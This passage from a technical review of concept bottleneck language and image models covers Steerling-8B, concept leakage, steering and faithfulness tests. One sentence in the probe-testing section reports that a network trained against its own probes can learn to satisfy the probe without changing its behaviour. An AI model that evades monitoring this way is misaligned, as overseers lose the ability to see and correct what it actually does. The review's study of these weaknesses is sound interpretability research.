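A name should also match the texts in which the concept's score is high. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.962 for detecting the named concepts in new text. If the correct answers came from Atlas, as they did in training, the AUROC mostly measures agreement with another model. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a name can be incomplete. In their example, a concept named "sports" also carries information about gender. The sum still gives the concept's effect on the output correctly, but the name describes only part of what caused that effect.

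### What the layer costs

To measure how much the concept layer worsens performance, Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary left-to-right models and diffusion models of various sizes, with and without the layer. They then fitted curves to describe how the loss falls as computation increases. The table uses their results to show the effect of 100 times as much computation.

| Type of model | Fall in loss without the layer | Fall in loss with the layer |
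|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 24% | 28% |
| Diffusion | 22% | 28% |

Models with the layer seem to improve faster as they grow, but this is probably because the layer puts the smallest ones at a disadvantage. The library is the same size in every model, so the concept layer takes up about 89% of the weights in a model with a 10-million-weight backbone, but only 4% in Steerling. Madsen and colleagues expect it to take up less than 1% in the largest models. They describe the performance penalty as a small, fixed offset that doesn't grow with scale. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) had called it a "fixed tax" in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* after finding that benchmark scores with and without the layer nearly overlapped at three model sizes.

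The evidence is weaker at Steerling's own size. The largest models without the layer used about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and Steerling used 760 times as many. Extending the small concept models' trend in a straight line predicts a loss of 2.25 for Steerling, while a curve that levels off predicts 2.61. The actual loss was 2.72. The curve's prediction was fairly close, which shows that a large concept model's loss is roughly predictable, but it doesn't show how well the same model would have done without the layer.

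Madsen and colleagues also compared Steerling with six open models of similar size, which they say used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 46.4% | 44.4% | 51.6% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 45.9% | 13.1% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2% | 17.4% | 49.3% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 65.4% | 48.7% | 60.0% |
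| Gemma 1 7B | 64.3% | 46.4% | 60.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9% | 70.3% | 61.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7% | 67.5% | 67.3% |

Steerling scores about 6 percentage points, or roughly a tenth, below the six models' average of 57.8%. It beats the two oldest models and falls well short of the other four on general knowledge. The models differ in training data and design as well as computation, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the concept layer. All six date from 2023 to early 2025.

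The residual may be much of the reason the loss in performance is small. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, Madsen and colleagues removed the residual so that every prediction had to go through the named and unnamed concepts. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a short passage, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its gain over guessing. They kept the residual for this reason. The design that Ismail and colleagues described in 2025 had no residual in the sum, so the two accounts of how much a stricter layer reduces performance are hard to reconcile.

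### How much goes through the concepts

The residual is a side channel, so a model could rely on it instead of on the concepts. To discourage this, training removes the residual at random some of the time. Madsen and colleagues then measure the share of a word's score that comes from concepts:

(|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|).

For "curved" in the invented example, this is (6.0 + 1.2)/8.0 = 0.9. Steerling averages 0.876 on new text, so the residual accounts for about 12%. Guide Labs also found that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is consistent with the test on the smaller model, because a model may need the residual while learning and depend on it less afterwards.

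The 0.876 combines named and unnamed concepts, and Madsen and colleagues don't report how much comes from each. If the named concepts in the example contributed only 1.0 and the unnamed one contributed 6.2, the share would still be 0.9, but the named concepts would explain very little of the prediction. The formula also uses absolute values. If the named concepts add 5 points, the unnamed ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the share is 10/11, or about 0.91, even though the concepts cancel out and the net score comes entirely from the residual.

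People can name the unnamed concepts afterwards by looking at the words each one favours. Guide Labs published 50 examples, including some that a list of topics would leave out. One concept favours British spellings, another favours closing brackets, and a third favours words for "you" in several languages. Some names fit only loosely. The concept labelled "Month Names" favours all twelve months, but also "Nikon" and "Rated". "Negation Meets Commerce" combines pieces of words like "wasn't" with "affordable" and "supermarket". Such a concept may well affect predictions, but there may be no simple name for what it does.

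### Steering with the concept vectors

If a name describes its concept vector, adding the vector should make the model write about the named topic. Madsen and colleagues add it to the activation vectors at a chosen layer and every later one. They expected this to work better than steering with a probe's direction, because Steerling already uses the concept vector to make its predictions.

At first, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered the model, and the text became noticeably worse. The model had learned to use these vectors in the final sum, but training had never added them to its earlier layers. So Madsen and colleagues included four short rounds of steering practice in a later stage of training. Two extra losses rewarded the model for raising a concept's score when its vector was added, and for favouring words typical of that concept.

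The steering test used 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model gave each text two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how clearly it expressed the concept and one for how well it read. The last column shows the harmonic mean of the two average ratings.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
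| Steering, before the later training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after the later training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expresses the concept more strongly than a prompt does, but the text reads worse, and the combined scores are almost equal. The first three rows come from the earlier version of the model, so prompting might also have improved with the later training. The results give some support to the vectors' names, since adding a vector usually produced text about the named topic. But the practice rounds trained the model to respond this way, so later success is weaker evidence of what the vector contributes when nobody is steering.

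Suppressing a concept can also promote unrelated words. A concept's vector raises the scores of some words and lowers those of others, and its name usually describes only the words it raises. If a publishing concept adds 2 points to "publisher" and takes 1 from "problem", subtracting it lowers "publisher" by 2 but raises "problem" by 1. Madsen and colleagues saw this with a real publishing concept, where subtraction promoted words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". They solve this by subtracting only the positive contributions, which lowers "publisher" and leaves "problem" unchanged.

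Guide Labs also used the concepts to prevent harmful answers. On prompts about weapons, self-harm and similar subjects, the share of harmful responses fell from 80% to 29%. The company says this was a bigger improvement than it got by training a LLaMA model of similar size on 10,000 corrected examples. But the method both suppresses concepts and copies the concept scores of the sentence "I cannot help with that" onto the harmful prompt, and the copying could work even if every concept had the wrong name. The company doesn't report how often the method makes the model refuse harmless requests, and says it has only begun to test the method's reliability.

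### Use by other researchers

At least two outside groups have used Steerling. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) examined why the model became more overconfident after seeing certain examples in its prompt. The concepts whose contributions changed most were mainly about procedures and general reasoning, not medicine. The researchers used these contributions to explain the change, which can't show whether the concepts' names are accurate.

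*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) studies whether such methods, including Steerling, can correct a language model's errors. It concludes that they can't, even when the model represents the relevant information almost perfectly. The paper describes Steerling's concepts as coming from a medical atlas, but Madsen and colleagues count only about 8% of the library as medical.

### Other designs

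Other researchers let the model learn all its concepts, so they don't have to choose a list. Codebook Features, described in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), replaces each activation vector with a combination of a few vectors from a learned list. Training adjusts the list so that the model predicts words well and the combinations stay close to the original activations. This needs no labels, but people have to work out afterwards what each entry means, as with Steerling's unnamed concepts.

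*Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) also learns unnamed concepts, for tasks that involve understanding text. It exposes them at several layers and predicts from summaries of them. Steerling splits the vector only after the last transformer layer, so its sum shows which concepts are present at the end but not how earlier layers computed them.

Before Steerling, members of the Guide Labs team built a concept bottleneck language model for proteins, which generates amino acid sequences instead of text. As in Steerling, the concepts are part of the model, and a user can change them to influence its output. Guide Labs reports that the approach worked in models with billions of weights and gave biochemists fine control over the design of antibodies and other proteins. Madsen and colleagues note that the protein model used far fewer concepts than Steerling.

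Concept names are also easier to check in protein models, because some properties of a protein, such as its approximate electric charge, can be calculated from its sequence. A biochemist who raises a concept named "charge" can quickly calculate whether the new sequence has a higher charge. For a concept like "Risk and Danger" in Steerling, the only available check is the judgement of a person or another language model.

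## Concept scores that carry more than their names say

A concept score can carry information that the concept's name doesn't describe, even when the name fits well. "Curved beak" is either true or false, but its score can take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves room for other information. Researchers call this extra information "leakage". It matters most in concept bottlenecks, because people expect the final prediction to depend only on the named concepts.

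### Two birds with curved beaks

Curlews and whimbrels both have curved beaks, but whimbrels also have a striped crown. Suppose a bottleneck has to tell them apart without a concept for crown stripes, and g gives curlews a "curved beak" score of 0.9 and whimbrels a score of 0.6. Both scores round to "present", so a reader would see nothing wrong. But f receives the unrounded scores and can learn to answer "curlew" above 0.75 and "whimbrel" below it. The model then classifies every bird correctly, using a concept that can't distinguish the two species.

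A birdwatcher looks at a photograph of a whimbrel, sees that the beak is curved, and corrects the "curved beak" score from 0.6 to 1. The model then changes its answer from "whimbrel" to "curlew", because the correction, though accurate, erased the information the model was using.

Joint training can lead to this because leakage can lower the total loss. The usual concept loss for a concept that is present is −ln(score), which is 0.11 for a score of 0.9 and 0.51 for 0.6, or 0.31 on average. If both species scored 1, the concept loss would be zero, but f could only give each species a probability of 0.5, for a task loss of ln 2, or 0.69. With λ = 1, the leaking version has the lower total. Leakage can persist at a larger λ because the gap between the scores can shrink. Scores of 0.99 and 0.98 have an average concept loss of only 0.015, so λ would have to exceed about 46 before this smaller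 gap gave a higher total loss than two scores of 1.

### Leakage about the answer and about other concepts

Mutual information, written I(A; B), is the average number of bits that knowing A reveals about B. Espinosa Zarlenga, who also led the work on concept embeddings, uses it to define two kinds of leakage in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026). Task leakage means that a concept's score reveals more about the answer than the true concept does:

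I(score; answer) > I(true concept; answer).

If curlews and whimbrels are equally common, knowing that the beak is curved gives 0 bits of information about which of the two a bird is, while the score gives 1 bit. In inter-concept leakage, a concept's score gives more information about a different concept than the concept's true value does. For example, a "curved beak" score would leak if it also tracked wing colour beyond any real connection between beaks and wings.

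These quantities are hard to estimate for real networks, and researchers measure them in different ways. For example, *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures how much the scores further reduce uncertainty about the answer once the yes/no concepts are known.

### Concepts that should have been useless

Mahinpei, Clark et al. (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage can occur without joint training. Their network classified handwritten digits as odd or even using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all fours and fives from the data, so both concepts were always false and f should have been right 50% of the time. With sequential training, in which g learns the concepts without reference to the task, f was right 69% of the time.

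This worked because a score depends on how far an image is from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". A 9, which looks a little like a 4, might score 0.02 and a 0 only 0.0001. These small differences preserve some of the layout of the original images, and f can use them to predict the answer.

In a second experiment, the network had to predict whether at least two of three hidden numbers were positive, but the concept list covered only the first two. The answer depends on the third number whenever the first two differ in sign, so a model given only the two concepts can be right at most 75% of the time. A network given the true concepts reached 75%, but jointly trained bottlenecks exceeded 90%. Each of their two scores predicted the sign of the third number with an AUROC of about 0.75, although the three numbers were independent. Mahinpei and colleagues then added a third, unlabeled unit,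 hoping it would capture the missing concept, but it didn't do so reliably.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found leakage in Koh and colleagues' knee x-ray models by training bottlenecks with only one of the ten concepts at a time and comparing them with a predictor given that concept's true value.

| Model | Typical error (RMSE) with one concept, average of ten | With all ten concepts |
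|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Predictor given the true values | 0.69 | 0.16 |

With joint training, a single score was almost as useful as all ten, so it must have contained much more information about arthritis severity than the feature it was named after. The sequential models did slightly better than the true values, which is consistent with the digit experiment. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that independent training may be the only one of the three methods that works as intended.

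### Rounding the scores

One remedy is to round the concept scores to 0 or 1 before passing them to f. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data with deliberately uninformative concepts. Accuracy was high with unrounded scores and fell to about 50% with rounded ones, as it should when the concepts are uninformative.

In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) compared the two kinds of model on the bird photographs. For the "hard" models, they trained f on the true yes/no labels. To classify a photograph, they drew each concept as 0 or 1 according to its predicted probability, ran f, and averaged the results of 200 draws. Concept accuracy here is the share of photographs for which all 112 concepts are right.

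| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, concepts predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

With λ = 0.01, the joint model almost never got the whole list of concepts right but still correctly identified 82% of the birds. Its accuracy fell quickly when the researchers corrected its concepts, and the jointly trained models still made mistakes after every concept had been corrected. The hard models improved with corrections.

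The model in the last row addresses a weakness of ordinary hard models. If g predicts "fur" and "scales" separately, it may give each a probability of 0.5, and a quarter of the draws will show an animal with both. Havasi and colleagues therefore predict the concepts one after another, taking earlier predictions into account. This nearly matches the species accuracy of the best joint model, although their hard models also had a more flexible f than the joint ones. Sequential prediction took about seven times as long per round of training on hospital records, but only about 1.6 times as long on the birds.

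Predicting concepts in sequence can't supply a concept missing from the list, so Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of up to 100 unnamed yes/no units. The side channel recovered the lost accuracy, and corrections to the named concepts remained effective. A user can switch it off, as with the residual of a post-hoc bottleneck. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) argues that side channels sacrifice interpretability and that rounded scores can still leak information through concepts irrelevant to the task.

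Mahinpei and colleagues had found some support for the second point. They repeatedly divided images of digits into two groups at random, called each division a "concept", and used these concepts to predict whether a digit was even. With 100 such concepts, accuracy was 78% using the yes/no values and 92% using the unrounded scores. By the mutual-information definition, the 78% isn't leakage, because the true labels of these concepts contain the same information. But a long list of meaningless concepts still preserved much of the information in the image, as the random directions did in post-hoc bottlenecks.

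### Why a concept loss is not a bottleneck

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the concept loss. The loss requires that the concept can be worked out from the unit's value, but it allows the value to contain other information. For example, a unit could predict beak shape perfectly by being positive for every curved beak and negative for every straight one, while its decimal places encode the species. In the extreme case, one unit could encode the entire photograph and still satisfy the concept loss.

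Their solution, the minimal concept bottleneck, adds the reverse requirement that the concept should predict the unit's value. The full loss is

L = T + β · C + γ · Σⱼ (zⱼ − tⱼ)²,

where T and C are the task and concept losses, β and γ are weights, and zⱼ is the value of unit j before σ turns it into a score. For a yes/no concept, the target tⱼ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. In the example of the two birds, scores of 0.9 and 0.6 correspond to z values of 2.2 and 0.4. Their penalties are (2.2 − 3)² = 0.64 and (0.4 − 3)² = 6.76, and both fall to zero only when the two species have the same value. During training, the method also adds random noise to each unit, which makes it hard for f to use any small differences that remain.

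To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues leave some known facts about the images out of the concept list, then check how much of the uncertainty about these facts the units remove beyond what the true concepts reveal. The table shows the results for computer-generated scenes, where the task is to name an object's shape, and for the bird photographs, where fewer than half of the attribute groups serve as concepts.

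| Model | Scenes: leakage | Scenes: task accuracy | Birds: leakage | Birds: task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 45.5% | 100% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Standard bottleneck | 18.1% | 100% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Minimal, low γ | 2.5% | 100% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Minimal, medium γ | 0.2% | 32.2% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| Minimal, high γ | 0.0% | 30.1% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

In the scenes, the concepts reveal little about the shape, so a model that used only the concepts could not predict it well. With a low γ, measured leakage is just 2.5%, yet the model still classifies every shape correctly, so the scores must still contain information about the shape. The measure misses this because it tests only for the facts that were left out, the colours of the floor and walls, and not for the shape itself.

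The penalty worked less well on photographs. Leakage for birds fell from 3.8% to 2.4%, a drop not much larger than the margin of error. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, leakage fell only from 18.5% to 17.6%, while task accuracy fell from 73.8% to 70.5%. Almudévar and colleagues argue that lower task accuracy shouldn't count against their method, because it indicates that predictions rely less on information outside the concepts. This argument is convincing for the scenes, but on CIFAR-10 the model lost accuracy and kept nearly all of the measured leakage. They acknowledge that removing leakage completely remains difficult on varied images.

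The concept scores stayed accurate, with a drop from 96.3% to 95.8% for birds at the highest γ. Minimal bottlenecks with a low or medium γ generally gained the most from corrections, whereas correcting several concepts in a standard bottleneck sometimes increased its error.

Two models that pass only yes/no concepts to f classified birds with 75.5% and 73.5% accuracy, about the same as the minimal bottleneck with a high γ. Their underlying units leaked as much extra information as those of a standard bottleneck, but rounding kept it from reaching f. The minimal bottleneck's penalty also reduces the extra information in the scores themselves.

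### Penalising leakage directly

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, put a measure of task leakage into the training loss. Their model classifies news articles from a picture and a short text. For each concept, the penalty is

((I(score; answer) − I(label; answer)) / H(answer))²,

where the label is the concept's value in the training data and H(answer) is the total uncertainty about the answer. The penalty is zero when the score reveals exactly as much about the answer as the label does.

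They also changed f, because if f can only add up weighted scores, training may push g to distort the scores to make up for what f can't compute. In their version, each concept contributes to each class through its own learned curve, which a person can still plot and read.

In tests on four news categories, the penalty reduced task leakage by 73%, from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell only from 98.18% to 97.97%. The curves halved the error in the concept scores and reduced leakage by 30%. For example, early in training, typical scores for the concept "athletic performance" differed between articles on food, music and technology, although none of these has much to do with athletics. Later, the three sets of scores nearly merged.

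The results were more mixed on 15 species of birds. With the larger of two underlying networks, the method reached 85.3% accuracy, compared with 72.3% for an independent bottleneck and 95.8% for a network without concepts. But it leaked more than the independent bottleneck (0.045 against 0.025).

The penalty can also miss two kinds of problem. It compares only amounts of information, so a score could lose some information about the answer that belongs to its concept and gain an equal amount that doesn't. It also treats the training labels as correct. For the news articles, these labels are similarity scores from other AI models, and they may contain information beyond the concept. If those models rate food articles as more athletic than music articles, the penalty will preserve the difference.

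Moreau and colleagues tested corrections on the news articles and found that only their model kept improving as they corrected more concepts. The independent bottleneck improved at first and then got slightly worse.

### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and few people will use an inaccurate model just because its concept scores are pure. The missing information therefore has to reach f, and the concern should be whether it interferes with corrections.

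Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** the rest of the layer contains all the information about the answer that the named concepts lack.
- **Localisation:** what a concept contributes to the answer is contained in the part of the layer that a correction changes.

A benign version of the bird model would score both species 1 for "curved beak" and record the crown stripes in a separate unit. Correcting the beak score would then leave the crown information intact.

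To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that measures the error in the final prediction when all the named concepts are replaced with their true values and the rest of the layer is left unchanged. The experiments used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. Several leaky designs that barely responded to corrections without the extra loss became more accurate as more concepts were corrected when they were trained with it.

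The main example, which has 22 concept units and 500 unnamed ones, classified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independent bottleneck with the same 22 concepts. Their concept scores were almost equally good, with AUROCs of 0.937 and 0.939. Espinosa Zarlenga also listed the five units with the largest weights for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two independent bottlenecks from different training runs (4.5). Without the extra loss, the overlap was 2.0.

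The paper concludes that, by the field's usual measures, the leaky model is no less interpretable than the strict one. It calls most claims to the contrary unfalsifiable because they don't define interpretability in a testable way. But the comparison of weights is weaker evidence than it seems, because five hundred small weights can together affect a prediction more than five large ones. The 26-point difference in accuracy also suggests that the unnamed units determine many of the predictions.

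### When only some concepts are corrected

The extra loss trains the model for a person who corrects every concept, but a radiologist with a long list is more likely to correct two or three. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied such partial corrections in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*.

They first prove that the two conditions for benign leakage don't guarantee that corrections help. Localisation can hold exactly and sufficiency almost exactly, and correcting a concept can still increase the error by any amount. The reason is that f learns from particular combinations of concept scores and unnamed units, including combinations in which a score is wrong. For example, suppose a model computes

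grade = 2 · spur + extra,

and the unnamed "extra" unit has learned to make up for bone spurs that g tends to miss. On one x-ray, g gives the spur a 0 instead of a 1, the extra unit is 2, and the grade of 2 is correct. If a radiologist corrects the spur to 1, the grade becomes 4.

Verghese and colleagues tested this on the bird photographs with 80 lists of 50 concepts. For each model, they corrected the concepts in 512 random orders and checked after each correction whether the average loss was higher than before any corrections. With training for the fully corrected case, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the loss instead of increasing it. But in 91.2% of the orders, the loss was still above its starting value at least once along the way.

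They therefore add a second loss, which is positive only when one more correction increases the error:

max(0, error after the correction − error before it).

Training samples such corrections at random, from the first to the last. With both losses, the share of harmful orders fell to 51.4%, and the average worst increase fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Species accuracy hardly changed (77.9% with neither loss, 78.2% with the first and 78.1% with both), but the concept scores were slightly less accurate than with neither loss.

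Most of the remaining harm is thus very small, but these are averages over many photographs, and a correction that helps on average can still turn a right answer into a wrong one for a particular bird or patient. Lists that left out more relevant information also tended to cause more harm, so the problem is worst when Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage necessary.

### What the two sides disagree about

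Researchers disagree about whether leakage makes corrections unreliable. Havasi and colleagues and Almudévar and colleagues found that it can, but the later experiments show that whether it does depends heavily on training. It is still unclear whether people can rely on a few corrections to a leaky model, since about half of the correction orders remained harmful even with the best training so far.

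The two sides disagree less about accuracy. Both find that strict bottlenecks are less accurate when the concept list is incomplete. Almudévar and colleagues accept this loss of accuracy in exchange for a prediction based on the concepts, while Espinosa Zarlenga considers the loss too large for practical use.

Part of the dispute is over what to call leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga counts information in separate, unnamed units as leakage, while Havasi and colleagues recommended such units in 2022 to avoid leakage. Almudévar and colleagues also suggest adding such a unit in future work. All three would keep information about crown stripes out of the "curved beak" score and store it elsewhere.

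They also mean different things by interpretability. For Almudévar and colleagues, a score is interpretable if its concept fully explains it. This can be tested, at least roughly, so the charge that such claims are unfalsifiable doesn't apply to their definition. Espinosa Zarlenga instead looks at whether the concept scores are accurate, whether correcting them helps, and whether f gives weight to sensible concepts. A model with 500 unnamed units can do well on all three, even if those units determine most of its answers.

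Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. This seems to confuse explaining a prediction with explaining the correct answer. Such a model's concept scores can't show why a bird is a whimbrel if the list lacks crown stripes, but a person can still recompute the model's answer from them, even when it is wrong. A person can't do this with a leaky model, and so can't rule out that the answer came from the photograph's background. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern, but considers them a general problem of neural networks and doesn't try to address it.

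## Testing whether a network uses what it exposes

A bird classifier can report accurate concept scores even if it computes its "curved beak" score from the plumage, or names the species without using that score. To detect such faults, researchers change one thing, such as a concept score, part of the photograph or the area a layer can take input from, and measure what else changes. A faithful explanation must meet several requirements, and each test checks only some of them.

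### Five conditions for a faithful explanation

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the Guide Labs team sets five conditions that exposed values must meet to explain an output:

- Nativeness: the values are part of the calculation that produces the output.
- Agreement: the explanation correctly predicts how an edit to a value will change the output.
- Validity: the edits stay within the range of situations that training covered.
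- Interpretation: each value's name accurately describes what the value encodes.
- Coverage: the values together account for at least a chosen share of the output, and the explanation reports what is left over.

Agreement has a precise form. If Δ is the actual change in the output after an edit, and Δ̂ is the change that the explanation predicts in advance, then |Δ − Δ̂| must not exceed a chosen tolerance. Suppose an x-ray model computes

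grade = 2 · (the larger of narrowing and spur),

and both scores are 1, so the grade is 2. An explanation that credits each concept with one point predicts that setting the spur to 0 will lower the grade by 1. In fact the grade stays at 2, so the explanation is off by a whole point.

A model can meet one condition and fail another. Debot and Marra give the example of a bottleneck with a linear f and one unnamed unit that encodes the answer. A reader can calculate the effect of any edit exactly, so agreement holds. But the model can take its whole answer from the unnamed unit, and then the named concepts cover none of it.

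The table shows which conditions each arrangement meets by design. "No" means only that the design doesn't guarantee the condition. The Guide Labs team discusses probes and bottlenecks, and the column for side outputs is based on the team's definitions.

| Condition | Probe | Side output | Concept bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | No | No | Yes |
| Agreement | No | No | Yes, if f only adds up weighted scores |
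| Validity | No | No | Only if training included such edits |
| Interpretation | No | No | No |
| Coverage | No | No | Yes, if there is no side channel |

Neither a probe's score nor a side output is part of the calculation that produces the final prediction.

In a concept bottleneck model, whether changing a concept's value is a valid test depends on how f, the part that predicts the output from the concepts, was trained. A radiologist's correction resembles f's training inputs if f was trained independently, but it can fall far outside their range if f was trained jointly with the part that predicts the concepts.

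No design guarantees that a network will be interpretable. Training on concept labels pushes each score to track the concept it is named after, but the score may instead track something that usually occurs with that concept. Most of the tests on bird classifiers look for this fault.

### Testing a probe by changing the activations

To find out whether a network uses what a probe reads, researchers have to edit the activation vector, as in amnesic probing. The result depends on which direction the probe finds, and several directions may predict the concept about equally well.

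Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that ordinary least-squares probes tend to find misleading directions. Such a probe gives too much weight to directions along which the activations hardly vary, if these happen to correlate with the concept. In the simplest case, where the directions are uncorrelated with one another, the weight of each is

c / (v + λ),

where v is the variance along the direction, c is its covariance with the concept, and λ is a penalty on large weights. An ordinary least-squares probe has λ = 0.

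| Direction (invented numbers) | Variance v | Covariance c | Weight, λ = 0 | Weight, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.02 |

Direction A accounts for 25 times as much of the variation in the concept as B (c²/v is 1 for A and 0.04 for B). But without a penalty, the probe points mostly along B. Moving the activations along the probe's direction would mostly change B, which may have little to do with how the network represents the concept.

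Emneby and colleagues tested this on a small transformer and on Llama-2-7B. As they increased the penalty, edits along the probe's direction first became better at producing the intended effect and then worse. The best penalty gave directions very similar to those they found by optimising the edits' effect directly.

If an edit along a probe's direction has no effect, the probe may have the wrong direction for a concept that the network does use. A clear effect, larger than that of a random edit of the same size, is stronger evidence because it shows that the network responds to that direction at that layer. It doesn't show that the direction represents only the named concept.

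Training a network against its own exposed features can make them less faithful, because the network may learn to satisfy the probe without changing the behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found this with a frozen probe.

### How much the bird concepts can explain

In October 2026, Saralajew and colleagues published an audit of bottlenecks trained on the standard bird photographs. They first asked how accurately anyone could name the species from the concepts alone. They used the original labels, in which a crowdworker recorded the concepts visible in each photograph, and kept the 112 concepts that most researchers use.

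Of three kinds of classifier trained on these labels without the photographs, the best was a small neural network, which named 37.5% of the birds correctly. Guessing would get 0.5%. Reported accuracies for concept bottlenecks are commonly above 70%, so these models must be using information that the labels don't contain.

This doesn't prove that the bottlenecks are flawed. Only one crowdworker labelled each photograph, and some workers marked body parts that the photograph doesn't show. A network may also detect degrees of a concept, such as how curved a beak is, that a yes/no label leaves out. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37% as the middle of a rough range, not an upper limit.

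They also compared the labels for individual photographs with the majority-vote labels, which are the same for every bird of a species. The two agreed on only about 82% of photograph-concept pairs. Keeping only the labels that crowdworkers were most certain about raised agreement to just 84%. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the crowdworker saw a concept that the species label marks as absent.

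A network that predicted exactly what the crowdworkers saw would therefore score about 82% on the species labels, whereas the audited bottlenecks scored about 95%. Some of the difference may come from the crowdworkers' mistakes, but such a high score suggests that the networks predict features typical of a species even when the photograph doesn't show them.

### The bypass gap

A network could exceed the reference range by using information that is not in its concept scores. To test for this, Saralajew and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the species from a finished network's concept scores alone. The bypass gap is the network's accuracy minus this classifier's.

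They tested both an ordinary, jointly trained bottleneck and a concept embedding model, which shows the user one probability per concept but passes f a vector for each.

| Model | Labels used in training | Network's own accuracy | Accuracy from the concept scores | Bypass gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embeddings | Species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 7.2 |
| Ordinary bottleneck | Species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 3.6 |
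| Concept embeddings | Each photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 15.3 |
| Ordinary bottleneck | Each photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% | 1.0 |

A gap could also arise if a linear classifier is too simple to extract the information in the scores. To check this, the researchers gave the same kind of classifier the hidden vectors of the concept embedding model. It reached 75.0% with species labels and 68.6% with photograph labels, close to the network's own accuracy. The vectors therefore contained the information missing from the scores, in a form that a linear classifier could use.

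The ordinary bottleneck's gap is harder to interpret because f has no other input in the standard design, so there should be nothing to bypass. Saralajew and colleagues point out that f was trained together with the rest of the network, whereas their classifier was trained on finished scores, which may explain part of the gap. They warn against comparing the 3.6 points directly with the 7.2.

A large gap, backed by a check like the one on the vectors, shows that the concept scores can't account for all of the network's correct answers. A gap of zero doesn't show that the network uses the scores. The network might encode the species in both the scores and a side channel, but take its answer only from the side channel. The classifier would still do well on the scores.

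Debot and Marra's test replaces the side channel's values with ones that don't depend on the input. If the predicted class changes, the network relied on the side channel for that input. However, some changes may occur only because f has never received such a combination of values, which is a problem for the test's validity.

Their score is the share of predictions that stay the same, and its margin of error is easy to calculate. With n test inputs, the chance that the measured share is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). For 1,000 inputs, this gives a margin of about 4 percentage points at 95% confidence. (The paper gives 2 points in its example, which by its own formula would take about 4,600 inputs.)

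Neither test shows whether the concept scores measure the concepts they are named after. When Saralajew and colleagues rounded the scores of the models trained on species labels to yes/no values, the linear classifier lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. These values can identify a species well, but the network may have produced all of them by recognising the species first.

### Restricting what each score can see

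A standard image network can use almost the whole photograph to compute any concept score, so a "red wing" score can depend on the head or the background. Saralajew and colleagues measured how much this matters by building networks in which each feature depends on only a small square of the photograph.

In these networks, each concept has a head that compares every square of the picture with a learned vector. The concept's score is the best match anywhere in the picture. Training used only the concept labels. A linear classifier then predicted the species from the finished scores, so no information could bypass them.

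| Area behind each feature | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the picture | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

The pictures were 224 pixels wide. With 33-pixel squares, species accuracy fell from 72% to 43%, close to the 37% that the labels themselves support. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the ordinary scores came from outside a local patch.

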